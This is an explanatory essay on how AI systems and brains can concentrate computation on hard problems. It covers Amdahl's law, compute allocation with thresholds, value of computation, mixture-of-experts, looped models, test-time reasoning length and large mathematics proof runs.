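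Copying matters most for rare abilities. Byrnes's standard for human-level AI is John von Neumann, and no known upbringing reliably produces someone like him. If one child in a million could reach that level, the brains of all million would perform about 10³⁰ FLOP in total while growing up. Von Neumann's own brain learned everything he knew with about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rarity of his ability doesn't raise the amount of computation a well-designed machine would need. But a company that trained one such AI could copy it, which nobody can do with a person.

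Dwarkesh Patel argues that companies can therefore afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" in training, since they spread the cost over billions of sessions. This works better for skills that many customers need than for knowledge that is useful in only one workplace, such as why a particular company's software has a strange workaround. A new employee picks that up from a few conversations, but a model that needs thousands of examples may never get them, and few other copies could use the result. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. He says the AI companies hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find a way to learn from less data.

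## What a focused burst is and when it helps

A company with enough hardware to run a million copies of a model can also put all of it to work on one problem. Focusing compute can mean three things. An AI can do the same total computation in less time, concentrate it on fewer tasks, or concentrate it on fewer steps within a task, for example by using little compute on the routine parts of a proof and much more on the one step that might fail. Doing the same work faster only brings the answer sooner, while choosing tasks or steps better can change how many problems the AI solves.

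### Yudkowsky's argument about brains

Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that the human brain has "very poor support" for diverting processing power from one subsystem to another in real time. When someone does mental arithmetic with their eyes shut, their large visual cortex receives little visual input, but they can't use it for the calculation. The visual cortex takes on other work in people born blind, but nobody can make that change for just a few hours.

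Yudkowsky also pointed out that a computer can use one fast part to imitate many slow ones. A processor that takes a billion steps a second can work through 10 million very simple units in turn and still update each of them 100 times a second. The brain can't pool its slow neurons into one that fires trillions of times a second, so having billions of neurons to spare doesn't speed up long division. He expected that a machine could run simple, routine thinking orders of magnitude faster than its more demanding thoughts.

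Yudkowsky made a similar point about whole minds. People work on hard problems in groups because nobody can build a bigger brain. Six people have a fair advantage over one person, but a much smaller one than a single person has over six chimpanzees. He thought that perhaps no AI project would ever choose to divide its hardware among several AIs. This argument is less convincing for today's AI systems, because a trained model has a fixed number of parameters, even on a bigger machine. Extra hardware can run the model faster, let it work on a problem for longer or run more copies of it, and how much any of these helps depends on the task.

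### The brain during hard thinking

The brain's energy use hardly rises when it works on a difficult problem, though it should jump if the brain could greatly increase its total processing. In *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measurements and concluded that goal-directed thinking takes only about 5% more energy than rest. The largest change comes when a person goes from resting to an easy task, and making the task harder adds little.

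Another review, *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), gives 5% as the usual maximum, which is about 1% of the energy the whole body uses. It also discusses laboratory measurements of professional chess players, which found that a game took no significantly more energy than sitting and resting. These measurements don't support the popular belief that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day at tournaments.

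According to *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort*, some researchers doubt that hard thinking takes extra energy, since blood glucose stays steady during mental work. But experiments on animals have found that mental tasks deplete glucose in particular parts of the brain.

The brain's total energy use stays nearly constant, but energy shifts between regions. When people start a task, the regions it depends on use more, while the "default mode" regions, which are most active when the mind wanders, use less. Lennie reports that the visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when people go from darkness to watching a flickering pattern. He estimates that the cortex has enough energy for only about one neuron in 312 to send a strong signal at any moment. The brain therefore has to ration energy according to what it is doing, and he suggests that attention is partly a way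 of doing this.

According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also directs its effort by constantly predicting its sensory input and working mainly on the errors. One experiment found that unpredictable images raised oxygen use in the brain regions involved by about 10% compared with predictable ones. Practice also reduces the energy a task takes. *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks* (Xue, Rezayat and colleagues, 2026) measured glucose inside the neurons of mice and found that a task took significantly less fuel once the mice had learned it.

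So the brain redirects its effort more than Yudkowsky's remark suggests, but it redirects energy rather than circuits. When there is little to see, the visual cortex can receive less blood, but its synapses don't become available for arithmetic.

Energy is also an imperfect measure of computation. Lennie estimates that the cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy and that spikes account for 13% of the cortex's share. If the brain's energy use rose by 5% and all the extra energy went to spikes in the cortex, neurons there would fire almost twice as often. In the energy budget that Jamadar and colleagues cite, signalling uses 70% of the energy in grey matter, and the same rise would support only 16% more signalling. Even a doubling would be far smaller than the increase a computer operator can make by giving a job a thousand times as many chips for a minute.

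### The same work in less time

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, eight hours of work takes 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A machine with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about a thousand H100s at peak speed, could do that much in 29 seconds. A machine with 10¹³ FLOP/s would need 33 days of continuous running. The same program would give the same answer at all three speeds. The 29-second burst doesn't have to cost more, because renting a thousand chips for 29 seconds uses about as much chip time as renting one for eight hours.

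Speed matters most when there is a deadline. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that receives the next day's orders by midnight and must plan its delivery routes by 5 a.m. It can't start before the orders arrive, and it can't save up unused computing time from the afternoon. But if it rents its computers, it can do a whole day's worth of computation in those five hours.

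Dividing work among more machines helps only if they can work at the same time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severe this limit is. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n processors and the rest has to run on one, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Suppose that 99% of the eight-hour job can be divided. The other 1% takes 288 seconds however many processors there are. A thousand processors finish the rest in 28.5 seconds, so the job takes 5.3 minutes instead of the 29 seconds it would take if all of it could be divided. For most of that time, 999 of the processors are idle, and the operator pays for 11 times as much processor time as the work needs. No number of processors could speed up this job more than a hundredfold. If only 90% of it could be divided, the limit would be tenfold.

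In 1988 computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, where the work that can't be divided is often a smaller share of the total. This is a good reason to be optimistic about large computers in general, but a burst keeps the total amount of work fixed, so Amdahl's formula still applies.

A machine that could regroup its parts would do much better. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, compared several designs for a chip with enough resources for 1,024 small processors. They assumed that combining a number of small processors makes one whose speed grows with the square root of that number, so that all 1,024 together would make a single processor 32 times as fast as a small one. For a job that is 99% divisible, the greatest speed-ups were:

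| Design | Speed-up over one small processor |
|---|---|
| 1,024 small processors | 91 |
| Equal processors of the best size | 161 |
| One large processor and many small ones | 531 |
| Parts that combine for the serial steps and separate for the rest | 782 |

Using 1,024 processors' worth of resources to go 32 times as fast makes sense during the serial steps, because those resources would otherwise sit idle. The last design concentrates resources on the steps that hold up everything else, which Yudkowsky said neurons can't do. The design was hypothetical, and Hill and Marty left out the time and circuitry that regrouping would take.

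Waiting for the outside world has the same effect as a step that can't be divided. If a chemist spends half the day waiting for reactions to finish, an infinitely fast AI would finish the day's work only twice as fast. It could plan the next experiment during the wait, unless the plan depended on the result.

Working more slowly doesn't reduce the memory a program needs, either. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes at any speed, so a machine that runs it a hundred times more slowly has to hold all of it for a hundred times as long. Running it in a burst frees the memory sooner, but the whole model has to be loaded again before the next burst. At 10 gigabytes a second, loading takes 50 seconds, which is longer than the 29 seconds of computation. An AI that works in frequent, short bursts therefore has to stay loaded in memory between them.

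### When equal shares are best

Suppose an AI has X units of compute to divide among several tasks, and x units spent on task i bring a return of rᵢ(x). It should choose the shares that

maximise r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + …, with x₁ + x₂ + … = X

If returns diminish smoothly, every task that gets any compute should have the same marginal return, which is the gain from one more unit of compute. Otherwise the AI could do better by moving compute from a task where it adds less to one where it adds more.

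When the tasks are all alike, this rule gives them equal shares, and focusing on one is a mistake. For example, suppose 100 units of computing power are divided among four tasks, each of which returns √x when given x units. Equal shares of 25 return 5 each, or 20 in total, while putting all 100 units into one task returns only 10.

Returns may diminish even faster than that. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an argument that most interesting tasks in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Yudkowsky presents this as one position in a debate, not as his own view. If the return on a task is the base-10 logarithm of the computing power used, ten tasks with 100 units each return 2 apiece, or 20 in total, while a single task with all 1,000 units returns 3.

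Tasks that benefit more from compute should get a larger share of it, but the gain over an even split can be modest. Suppose x units of compute return √x on one task and 3√x on another. The best way to divide 100 units is to give 10 to the first task and 90 to the second, for a total return of 31.6. Splitting the 100 units evenly returns 28.3. An even split would need 125 units to return 31.6, so in this case focusing saves a fifth of the compute.

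### Tasks that are worth nothing half done

Focusing can save much more when success has a threshold. Half a proof may be worthless, and so may a program that doesn't run. Suppose there are ten problems, of which eight need 1 unit of compute and two need 40. Giving each problem what it needs takes

(8 × 1) + (2 × 40) = 88 units

If every problem has to get the same amount, each must get 40 units, for a total of 400. If the AI split only 88 units equally, each problem would get 8.8. The AI would solve the eight easy problems, which need only 8 units in total, and waste the other 80.

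The saving from focusing is the hardest problem's requirement divided by the average requirement, which here is 40 ÷ 8.8, or about 4.5. It disappears if all ten problems need 40 units. But if one problem in a thousand needs 1,000 units and the others need 1, focusing reduces the total about 500-fold. How much an AI gains from focusing therefore depends on how much its problems vary in difficulty.

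Whether a focused burst helps also depends on what the solutions are worth. In the example, the first 8 units solve eight problems and the next 80 solve only two. Someone who values all the solutions equally and has plenty of other easy problems should work on those instead of the two hard ones.

With thresholds, a small change in the total computing time can completely change the best way to divide it. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company has delivery fleets in three cities, and a program can find savings in each fleet's routes. With five hours of computing, the company does best to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4 units.

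A computer can quickly find the best division if returns diminish throughout. But Conitzer and Sandholm proved that with thresholds the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast when there are many tasks. This holds even if the planner can predict exactly what each hour of computing will achieve. They proved it by showing that a fast method would also solve the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. The result is less of an obstacle when the amounts are modest whole numbers, because standard methods solve knapsack problems quickly in that case.

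### Deciding where to think

An AI that doesn't know in advance which problems are hard can still use only 88 units if it can recognise a correct solution and pick up where it left off, because it can work on each problem until it is solved. If it has to start again with twice as many units after every failure, each hard problem takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 units. The total is then 262, still well below 400.

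An AI that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has to judge each problem's difficulty beforehand, which also takes compute. Even with perfect judgement, focusing would stop helping if judging each of the ten problems took more than about 31 units of compute.

Working until a problem is solved also fails if the problem has no solution. The AI needs a rule for when to stop, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed one in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their idea, the *value of computation*, as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of the thinking. If the agent looks only one step ahead,

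value of computation = expected value of the best choice after thinking − value of the best choice now − cost of thinking

The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act.

Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that looks for metals. It can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1. The first site has a 1 in 8 chance of gold, worth 5. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of silver, worth 3, and the third has a 1 in 2 chance of copper, worth 2. The robot can test a site before it digs. The silver test takes 3 units of time and the others take 2. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times out of 15.

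Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which has an expected value of 1.5. Testing for silver first raises this to 2, because the robot digs if the silver is there and otherwise takes the guaranteed value of 1. Suppose each unit of time reduces the value by 0.1. The silver test adds 0.5 but takes three units of time, so its net value is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. This is higher than 0.12 for gold and 0.05 for copper, so the robot should test for silver first.

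If it finds silver, a copper test is useless, because even certain copper is worth less. A gold test would add 0.06 and cost 0.2, so the robot should stop testing and dig. If there is no silver, the copper test adds 0.5 for the same 0.2, so it is well worth doing. The same rule applies when the robot evaluates its options by computation instead of physical tests. A computation is worth nothing if no possible result would change what the agent does.

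*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives two everyday examples. A driver who suddenly meets an obstacle needs to react at once because every moment of thought adds to the danger. Someone choosing a retirement investment should think slowly and carefully, since the decision matters for decades and waiting another day does almost no harm.

An agent that tried to find the best sequence of thoughts would use more compute than it could save. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that this problem is intractable, but that some reasoning about what to compute is better than none. Programs that look one step ahead, as the robot does here, have beaten programs that don't consider the value of their computations.

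But looking one step ahead works badly with thresholds. If a problem needs 40 units, the first unit alone changes nothing, so a program following the one-step rule stops immediately, even if the solution would be worth far more than the computing it takes. The program can avoid this by considering longer blocks of work, but it then has many more possibilities to compare.

Psychologists have applied similar reasoning to people. A *resource-rational* account of human thought explains a habit or mental shortcut as a good use of limited time and mental capacity, even if an older theory might have called it a mistake. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* reports that researchers have described humans as "cognitive misers" who look for the least demanding way to reach a goal, and examines what they save by doing so.

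People who avoid mental effort are probably not saving many calories, since the brain's energy use barely changes. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that they are avoiding a missed opportunity, because someone who concentrates on one task can't use the same mental resources for anything else. On this account, mental tiredness is a signal to switch to something more worthwhile. This fits the theory of dividing a fixed total, in which using a unit of compute on one task means giving up whatever it could have achieved elsewhere. But resource-rational accounts are hard to test unless researchers can independently measure what people give up by thinking, because almost any behaviour makes the best use of resources under some assumption about how much that is.

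### Keeping watch between bursts

Bursts are useful only if a system can do less the rest of the time, and a system that has to monitor everything at once may never be able to. For example, a driver has to notice a child stepping off the kerb even while working out the route.

The brain can't go idle either. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* points out that the brain has to keep the heart beating, that people can't choose to stop hearing, and that neurons probably need to fire occasionally to avoid a build-up of toxic by-products. Jamadar and colleagues add that a much quieter resting brain would be slow to start a new task. People also seem to spread their attention even during demanding tasks. *Is the brain a resource-cheapskate?* (Goldfarb and Henik, 2014) contrasts studies in which the brain puts minimal effort into hard tasks with others in which it constantly spreads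 its mental energy.

How much this limits bursts depends on how much of the compute goes on monitoring. Suppose a share m of it has to run all the time, and the system can concentrate the rest into a fraction t of the time. During a burst it then runs at

m + (1 − m) ÷ t

times its average rate. If monitoring takes 20% of the compute and bursts fill a tenth of the time, the system runs at 8.2 times its average rate during a burst. If monitoring takes 95%, it reaches only 1.45 times the average.

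About 95% of the energy the brain uses during a task is energy it would use at rest anyway. But much of that goes to functions such as keeping cells alive, storing memories and letting the mind wander, rather than to monitoring its surroundings. A computer chip doesn't need to run unnecessary calculations to keep working.

Monitoring a situation can also take much less compute than responding to it. A small program can look for anything unexpected and start a larger one when it finds something, much as predictive coding lets the brain avoid fully processing all sensory input. If the small program runs constantly at 10¹³ FLOP/s and the large one runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1% of the time, together they use a fiftieth of the compute needed to run the large one constantly.

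The small program might miss something that only the large one could recognise. A simple sensor can detect smoke, but not a subtle flaw in an experiment or a change of mood in a negotiation, so an AI doing those jobs might have to use most of its intelligence all the time. This is much less of a problem for proofs, programs and other work that arrives as separate requests, because the hardware can serve other users between requests.

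## How AI systems concentrate computation in practice

An ordinary, or *dense*, language model uses all of its parameters for every token, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a hard arithmetic problem. Developers have found several ways to be more selective, and the most widely used one activates only some of the parameters for each token.

### Using part of a model

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks, which process each token after attention has brought in information from earlier ones. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in most layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. For each token, the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. The model combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, where another router chooses again. Many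 models also have a shared expert in each layer that processes every token, for knowledge that all text requires. A layer that uses 4 of its 64 ordinary experts and one shared expert has 5 of 65 experts active, or 7.7%.

For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models to find out how much compute a model saves by using only some of its experts for each token. In one set of experiments, they kept the FLOP per token fixed and varied the number of experts the router could choose from. At every training budget, models with more experts predicted text better, and the best ones used only 0.8% of their experts for each token. Splitting the same parameters into smaller and smaller experts improved predictions only up to a point.

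"Towards Greater Leverage" checks its results by comparing a mixture-of-experts model, which has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for each token, with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute, but it needs nearly three times as much memory because the hardware has to hold every expert in case the router chooses it.

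The saving also grew with the training budget, so mixture-of-experts seems to be another improvement whose benefit depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues, however, had treated its advantage over dense transformers as a constant factor of two. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) likewise found that the best share of parameters to activate shrinks as models grow. Kimi K2.6 uses 3.2% of its parameters for each token.

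### Fewer steps for easy tokens

A mixture-of-experts model normally gives every token the same number of experts, so hard tokens get no more compute than easy ones. Other designs vary the amount. With *early exit*, a token can leave the network after any of several layers. With *mixture-of-depths*, a router lets some tokens skip whole blocks of layers, within a budget that the developer fixes during training. A *looped* model applies the same block of layers to each token several times, so it could use two passes for an easy token and eight for a hard one without more parameters.

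*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a looped model that learns how many passes to use for each token. After each pass, a small extra layer outputs the probability that the token should stop there. Developers often report the savings as the average number of passes per token, but Wu, Heo and Tan found in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) that this average can be very misleading.

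In one example from the paper, a token's stopping probabilities imply an average of 3.7 passes, but the token runs all eight. The usual rule stops a token once its probabilities add up to 90%, and this token reaches only 82% after seven passes because the other 18% is on the last pass. The same thing happened in the paper's trained models, which had between 140 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their stopping probabilities implied averages of 3.6 to 3.8 passes, but tokens ran for an average of 7.6 to 7.9.

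A different training method reduced the real average to 2.8 passes per token in a model with 370 million parameters. But computers process many texts at once, and the whole batch has to wait for the token that needs the most passes. With 32 texts in a batch, the hardware ran 4.4 passes on average. A model that gave every token the same number of passes was almost as good for the same amount of computation. There was also little to gain, since a small model that always used three passes predicted text only slightly worse than one that always used eight.

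*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) had already presented a way to avoid most of this waiting. Its software forms new batches between passes, so tokens that still need work no longer hold up the others. On Ouro and another looped model, the software achieved up to 99% of the estimated maximum speed-up.

Skipping passes also leaves gaps, because later tokens need the keys and values those passes would have produced. *CHASE* (2026) adapts models to handle these gaps, and its models keep their quality while running about half of the repeated steps. However, a model with 140 million parameters ran at most 1.73 times as fast as the full version with 64 texts in a batch, and slightly slower with only one. Deeper models without loops were still better for the same number of FLOP. According to *How Much Is One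 Recurrence Worth?* (2026), earlier comparisons at equal compute found that looped models do worse at predicting text and recalling facts but as well or better at reasoning. Varying the work per token has so far saved much less than choosing among experts.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model that can't use more compute on a hard token can still use more on a hard problem by writing more tokens. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Each new token takes another pass through the network, and the model can build on everything it has written so far.

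It can also attempt the same question several times. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 51% with 14 attempts and 92% with 50. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the right answer, since picking one of the 50 at random still gives a 5% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer works if the model gives the right one more often than any particular wrong one. If the answer is a computer program, running tests may be enough to identify a correct one.

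A checker that makes mistakes limits the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, only about half of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts the model makes. The formula also exaggerates the gain when some questions are harder than others. A model with a 10% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest has an average success rate of 5% per attempt. Fifty attempts per question raise its success rate to just under 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

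Search uses the checker before a solution is complete. In *beam search*, the model writes several possible first steps, and a second network estimates how likely each is to lead to a correct answer. The program keeps the most promising ones, has the model write several continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. This avoids wasting compute on finishing solutions that started badly, but it relies on the second network's estimates at every step.

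### Choosing a method by difficulty

In an influential experiment on these methods, Snell, Lee and colleagues (*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, 2024) tested a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 500 questions from high-school mathematics competitions. They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model answered each correctly in 2,048 attempts. They then compared ways of using a budget of up to 256 answers per question.

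The best method depended on how hard the question was. Beam search beat independent attempts on fairly hard questions. On easy ones, it did worse as it used more computation, because it found solutions that the checking network scored highly for bad reasons, such as repetitive steps that added nothing. No method made much progress on the hardest questions.

The researchers also trained the model to revise its own answers. On easy questions, a single long series of revisions worked best, probably because the first answer was already nearly right. Harder questions generally needed a mixture of revisions and new attempts from scratch. The model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the researchers chose the final answer from the whole series instead of taking the last.

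Snell and colleagues saved up to three quarters of the compute by choosing the method according to each question's difficulty. With revisions, 64 answers per question did better than 256 independent attempts, and with search, 16 did nearly as well as 64. Every question had the same budget and only the method varied, so this result doesn't show the benefit of giving hard questions a larger share. The saving also leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question, 32 times the budget of 64 that produced the saving. A practical system would need a way to judge difficulty with much less compute.

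Later work has shown that, with the right search strategy and checking network, a model with one billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on similar mathematics questions.

### Trading training for running

Better training can make up for less compute during use, and vice versa. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method. Such a network can play its top-rated move immediately or first search through possible continuations. Jones found that ten times as much training compute let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute, down to the point where it did no search at all.

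He had expected a given amount of compute to help much more during play than during training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions.

Whether compute is better spent on training or on running the system depends on how much work the system will do. At Jones's rate, multiplying the training compute by ten cuts the compute needed to run the system to a fifteenth. This reduces the total if the system would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 times as much compute for running as for training. A system that will answer only a few questions should therefore have less training and more compute per question.

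Snell and colleagues made a similar calculation for language models. They compared their model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. The larger model costs 14 times as much to train and 14 times as much per token to run. If the smaller model gets the same total compute, it can use the saving to think longer, by a factor of

14 + 39 ÷ (tokens written in use ÷ tokens learned from in training)

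The 39 is 3 × 13, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model. A lightly used model that generates 0.16 tokens for every training token can think for about 258 times as long, compared with only about 16 times as long for one that generates 22 tokens for every training token.

The smaller model usually did better on easy and medium questions, especially if it would be lightly used. The larger model was generally better for the hardest questions and for heavy use. So how much extra time can substitute for a larger language model depends on the difficulty of the questions and how heavily the model will be used. More time helps with questions a model can already answer sometimes, but it does little for those beyond its abilities.

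### Chess without search

Chess networks show how far training can replace search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 rate every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and would have taken 8,864 days if it had not been run in parallel. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the ratings.

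To play a game, the transformer rates each legal move and chooses the best, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have memorised its moves, because almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. The researchers also ran a tournament between programs, with ratings on a different scale:

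| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's ratings | 2299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | not tested | 2711 |

The transformer learned much of Stockfish's skill but was still about 400 points weaker than Stockfish. AlphaZero and Leela each gained more than 400 points from search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network plays at grandmaster level from a single pass.

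A chess program can use a lot of compute even without search. The 270-million-parameter transformer reads 79 tokens for each of about 30 legal moves, which takes about 10¹² FLOP per turn at two FLOP per parameter per token. That is probably more arithmetic than Stockfish does in the 1.5 seconds it takes to rate the same moves on one processor core. Ruoss and colleagues asked whether a network could match search at all, and deliberately left efficiency aside.

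### Working before the question arrives

Some of the work on a question can begin before anyone asks it. For example, a programming assistant already has the user's files and could study them between requests. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting mathematics problems into the facts and the question. The model first saw the facts and wrote down anything that might be useful, then received the question along with its notes.

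With notes prepared in advance, models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on a harder one. The notes helped most when the question was easy to predict from the facts. When non-reasoning models could use plenty of compute to answer, the notes made them slightly worse, perhaps because some of the contents distracted them.

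This is almost the opposite of a burst, because it moves work from busy periods into idle time. It may increase the total amount of computation, since some of the notes are never used. When ten questions shared the same facts, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. But that figure is based on treating a token written while the user waits as ten times as expensive as one written in advance, because fast responses need more hardware. The newspaper company that plans its delivery routes overnight could similarly save time at night by working out the driving times between streets in the afternoon.

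### Knowing when to stop

Reasoning models mostly set the length of their own reasoning, and the right length varies widely. On a set of competition mathematics problems, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning six open-weight models do after first reaching their highest accuracy. Each model reasoned through 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, 16 times per question. The researchers then cut off each piece of reasoning at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64% of the reasoning came after accuracy first peaked. By the end, accuracy had fallen by nine percentage points.

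They also calculated what an ideal controller could achieve if it knew in advance how accurate the model would be at every stopping point. With full reasoning, the models were right about 72% of the time.

| What the controller can choose | Reasoning needed to match 72% | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All or none of the reasoning, for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
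| A separate stopping point for each attempt | 14.2% | 81% |

A sevenfold saving from perfect stopping is an upper limit that no real system could reach. It is probably also somewhat exaggerated, because the controller picks the best of many noisy measurements, some of which are high by luck. The researchers tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of their ideal versions. Even so, these models clearly use a lot of compute after it has stopped helping. The largest has only 32 billion parameters, and newer, larger models may judge better when to stop.

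Extra reasoning is often wasteful but not harmful. On one set of mathematics problems, 79% of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy then fell by less than two points. On difficult science questions, a smaller share, 61%, came after the peak, but accuracy fell by 17 points. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also found that models often reach the right answer early and then abandon it, mainly because of errors in logic or in reading images, rather than in arithmetic.

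Long reasoning and wrong answers may occur together only because hard questions cause both. *When More Thinking Hurts* tested this by comparing cases where a model reasoned at length on its own with those where the researchers forced it to continue. As reasoning length increased from 6,000–8,000 tokens to 12,000–16,000, accuracy fell from 54% to 47% in the first group and from 54% to 48% in the second. The similar fall under forced lengths suggests that the extra reasoning itself causes some of the drop in accuracy.

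Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed questions to bring out this problem. In one kind, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek's R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. But R1 didn't show this drop when the researchers set the length by instruction, so its long reasoning may have been a sign of confusion rather than the cause.

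In the same experiments, models misjudged difficulty, reasoning for longer as researchers added distractions to a question that stayed trivial. OpenAI's o3 did worse when the wording resembled a famous paradox, and improved when extra distractions obscured the resemblance. Apparently it treated the familiar wording as a sign of a hard problem. The questions were artificial, and longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests.

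*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models tend to write very long reasoning for simple problems and too little for complex ones. Their answers to trivial questions can be tens or hundreds of times as long as those of models that don't reason, with hardly any gain in accuracy.

More tokens don't always mean more thorough thinking, either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that, on hard questions, models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. The models gave up on promising approaches too early. They needed to devote more of their reasoning to a single idea, and cutting it short would not necessarily have helped.

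### Large runs on single problems

Mathematics suits huge bursts of computation because a proof checker such as Lean can identify a correct proof among any number of failures. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof.

Some recent results needed surprisingly little compute. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions or major progress on ten long-standing open problems, all from an internal version of its Astra model. The tokens used to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem, at the price of the company's cheaper Sol model. thezvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that a full account would also include failed attempts and part of the cost of developing Astra.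 If OpenAI tried the model on 1,000 problems at $200 each and published the ten successes, each success cost $20,000, counting the failures.

After another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on that problem with different amounts of test-time compute. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that human progress was probably slow because experts believed the conjecture was true and had put their effort into proving it instead of looking for a counterexample. If so, a lack of compute may not have been what held people back.

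The largest run with published figures was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite, in finite time. Genewein and colleagues specify that the proof was for the version with an outside force acting on the fluid. According to The Next Web, about 10,000 agents worked in parallel for about 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

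That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, together they wrote 158 billion tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, those would cost $6.3 million, which fits the executives' description. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the number of FLOP can only be a guess. With 10¹¹ active parameters, the run would have taken 3 × 10²² FLOP, as much as a brain performs in a year at Carlsmith's central estimate. With ten times as many active parameters, it would have taken ten brain-years.

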